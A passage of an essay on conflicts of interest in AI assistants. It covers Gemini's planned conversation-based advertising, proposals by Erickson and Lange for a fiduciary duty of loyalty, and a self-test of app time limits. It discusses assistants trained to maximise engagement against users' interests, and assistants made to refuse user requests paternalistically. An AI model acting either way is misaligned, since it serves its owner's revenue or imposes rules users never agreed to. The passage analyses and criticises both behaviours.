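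Google seems to be moving in the same direction. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that a job advertisement from Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, revealed plans to base advertising in Gemini on people's conversations. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) adds that Google wants to use several messages from a chat to choose relevant advertisements. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google already sells advertising in AI Mode, its conversational search service, and is extending it to follow-up questions in the United States.

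Keeping advertisements out of Gemini would prevent a new conflict, but it wouldn't remove the existing one over YouTube.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawmakers could hold AI assistants to the duty of loyalty that investment advisers owe their clients. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online services as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties because of the information they hold. Two papers from 2026 develop related ideas for AI assistants.

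Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that an assistant designed to come across as a trusted adviser should meet an adviser's standards. When a conflict arises, the assistant would have to disclose it, avoid it or refuse to help. For example, an assistant on a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about small-business loans. Disclosure is the weakest of these options, since advisers in Cain and colleagues' experiments gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict they couldn't avoid.

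Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes four duties for whoever controls an assistant:

- Loyalty means acting in the user's interest and not letting the pursuit of engagement override it. The company could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and have outsiders review its training.
- Care includes looking for harms that build up too gradually for a user to notice.
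- Candour means not overstating what the company will provide, and telling users about important changes before making them.
- Good faith means changing the assistant only for purposes that fit what users signed up for.

Lange's rule for conflicts is stricter than Erickson's. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict so that it doesn't influence decisions, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. A user wouldn't have to prove harm. Lange compares the company to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture the trustee profits from. The trustee has breached a duty even if the investment succeeds.

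If this rule covered Gemini's advice about YouTube and Google kept YouTube, Google could try to neutralize the conflict by giving the work on limits to a team whose pay and promotion don't depend on how much people watch. If that failed, Gemini would have to stop advising on YouTube limits. It could refer users to an independent service, but that would help only those who followed up on the referral.

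Lange would apply the duties to assistants that invite people to rely on them over time, including a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months. The duties wouldn't necessarily cover an open-weight model that a person runs on their own computer. The proposal describes how companies should organize themselves, so lawmakers would still have to decide who could sue and what the penalties would be.

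Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's idea in 2019, arguing that a company can't be loyal to its users while also serving shareholders who profit from those users' attention. Lange also cites objections that such a duty would be hard to enforce at scale and that calling companies fiduciaries could displace stronger measures, such as breaking them up or restricting how they earn money.

A duty of loyalty to users can be useful even when it conflicts with shareholders' interests. Financial firms have shareholders too, and clients still got better annuities in American states that imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers. If disloyalty costs a company enough in court, shareholders also have a reason to want loyalty. But the shareholder objection is harder to answer when a company's main business is selling attention, as Meta's is. A broker who recommends a better annuity can still make a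 sale, but Meta has no other product to sell to a user who stops scrolling.

Lange points out that a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a company may train its assistant to increase engagement, and that influence is hard to remove afterwards with current methods. Lange also warns that companies might adopt the recommended procedures and claim to comply while leaving the conflict in place.

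### When the user changes their mind

An assistant loyal to the user could become overbearing. If it refuses a late-night request for 20 more minutes, it follows the user's plan, but the user may have a good reason to change that plan, such as wanting to watch a friend's live broadcast.

Erickson argues that a fiduciary assistant should advise people without acting as a moral authority. It could still answer questions about gambling, for example, but warn of the risks and suggest a helpline to someone who showed clear signs of a problem.

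Lange puts more weight on what the user has authorized. In one of Lange's examples, a developer makes its assistant resist users' requests more often because the developer believes this is good for them. The developer announces the change and expects it to reduce engagement, so it isn't acting out of greed. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, because users didn't agree to follow the developer's view of how they should live.

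The assistant could largely avoid this problem by asking, when the user sets the limit, what it should do if they later want more time. The user might choose a reminder, a 20-minute wait or a refusal until the next day, perhaps with a few exceptions a month. An assistant that refused at 11 p.m. would then be following the user's instructions. The user should also be able to end the arrangement after a delay, because people's goals can change.

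Someone would still have to judge, for instance, whether an unusual request counts as an exception. Lange wants independent reviewers to check these judgements, which makes sense because an owner could be too lenient about its own product or too strict about a rival's.

### Testing one limit

Anyone who limits an app on their phone can find out today how firm the limit is:

1. Set the shortest daily limit available and use the app until the time runs out.
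2. Try to continue. Count the taps and time any wait.
3. Try to raise or delete the limit, and see whether the change applies immediately.
4. Open the same service in a browser and on another device, such as a television.
5. Ask the assistant for a neutral table of every tool that could enforce the limit, including other companies' tools. Then ask it for 20 more minutes and see whether it mentions the original plan.
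6. Write down the past week's total use on all devices, restore the limit you want, and compare the totals again in a month.

A limit you can get past in under a minute without help is only a reminder. That may be enough for someone who just loses track of time. Someone who expects to give in could install a stricter blocker or ask a friend to set the passcode, then try to get past the limit again.

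People who want to limit their gambling shouldn't test a block by trying to bet. They can ask their bank which payments the block covers and how long they would have to wait after switching it off.
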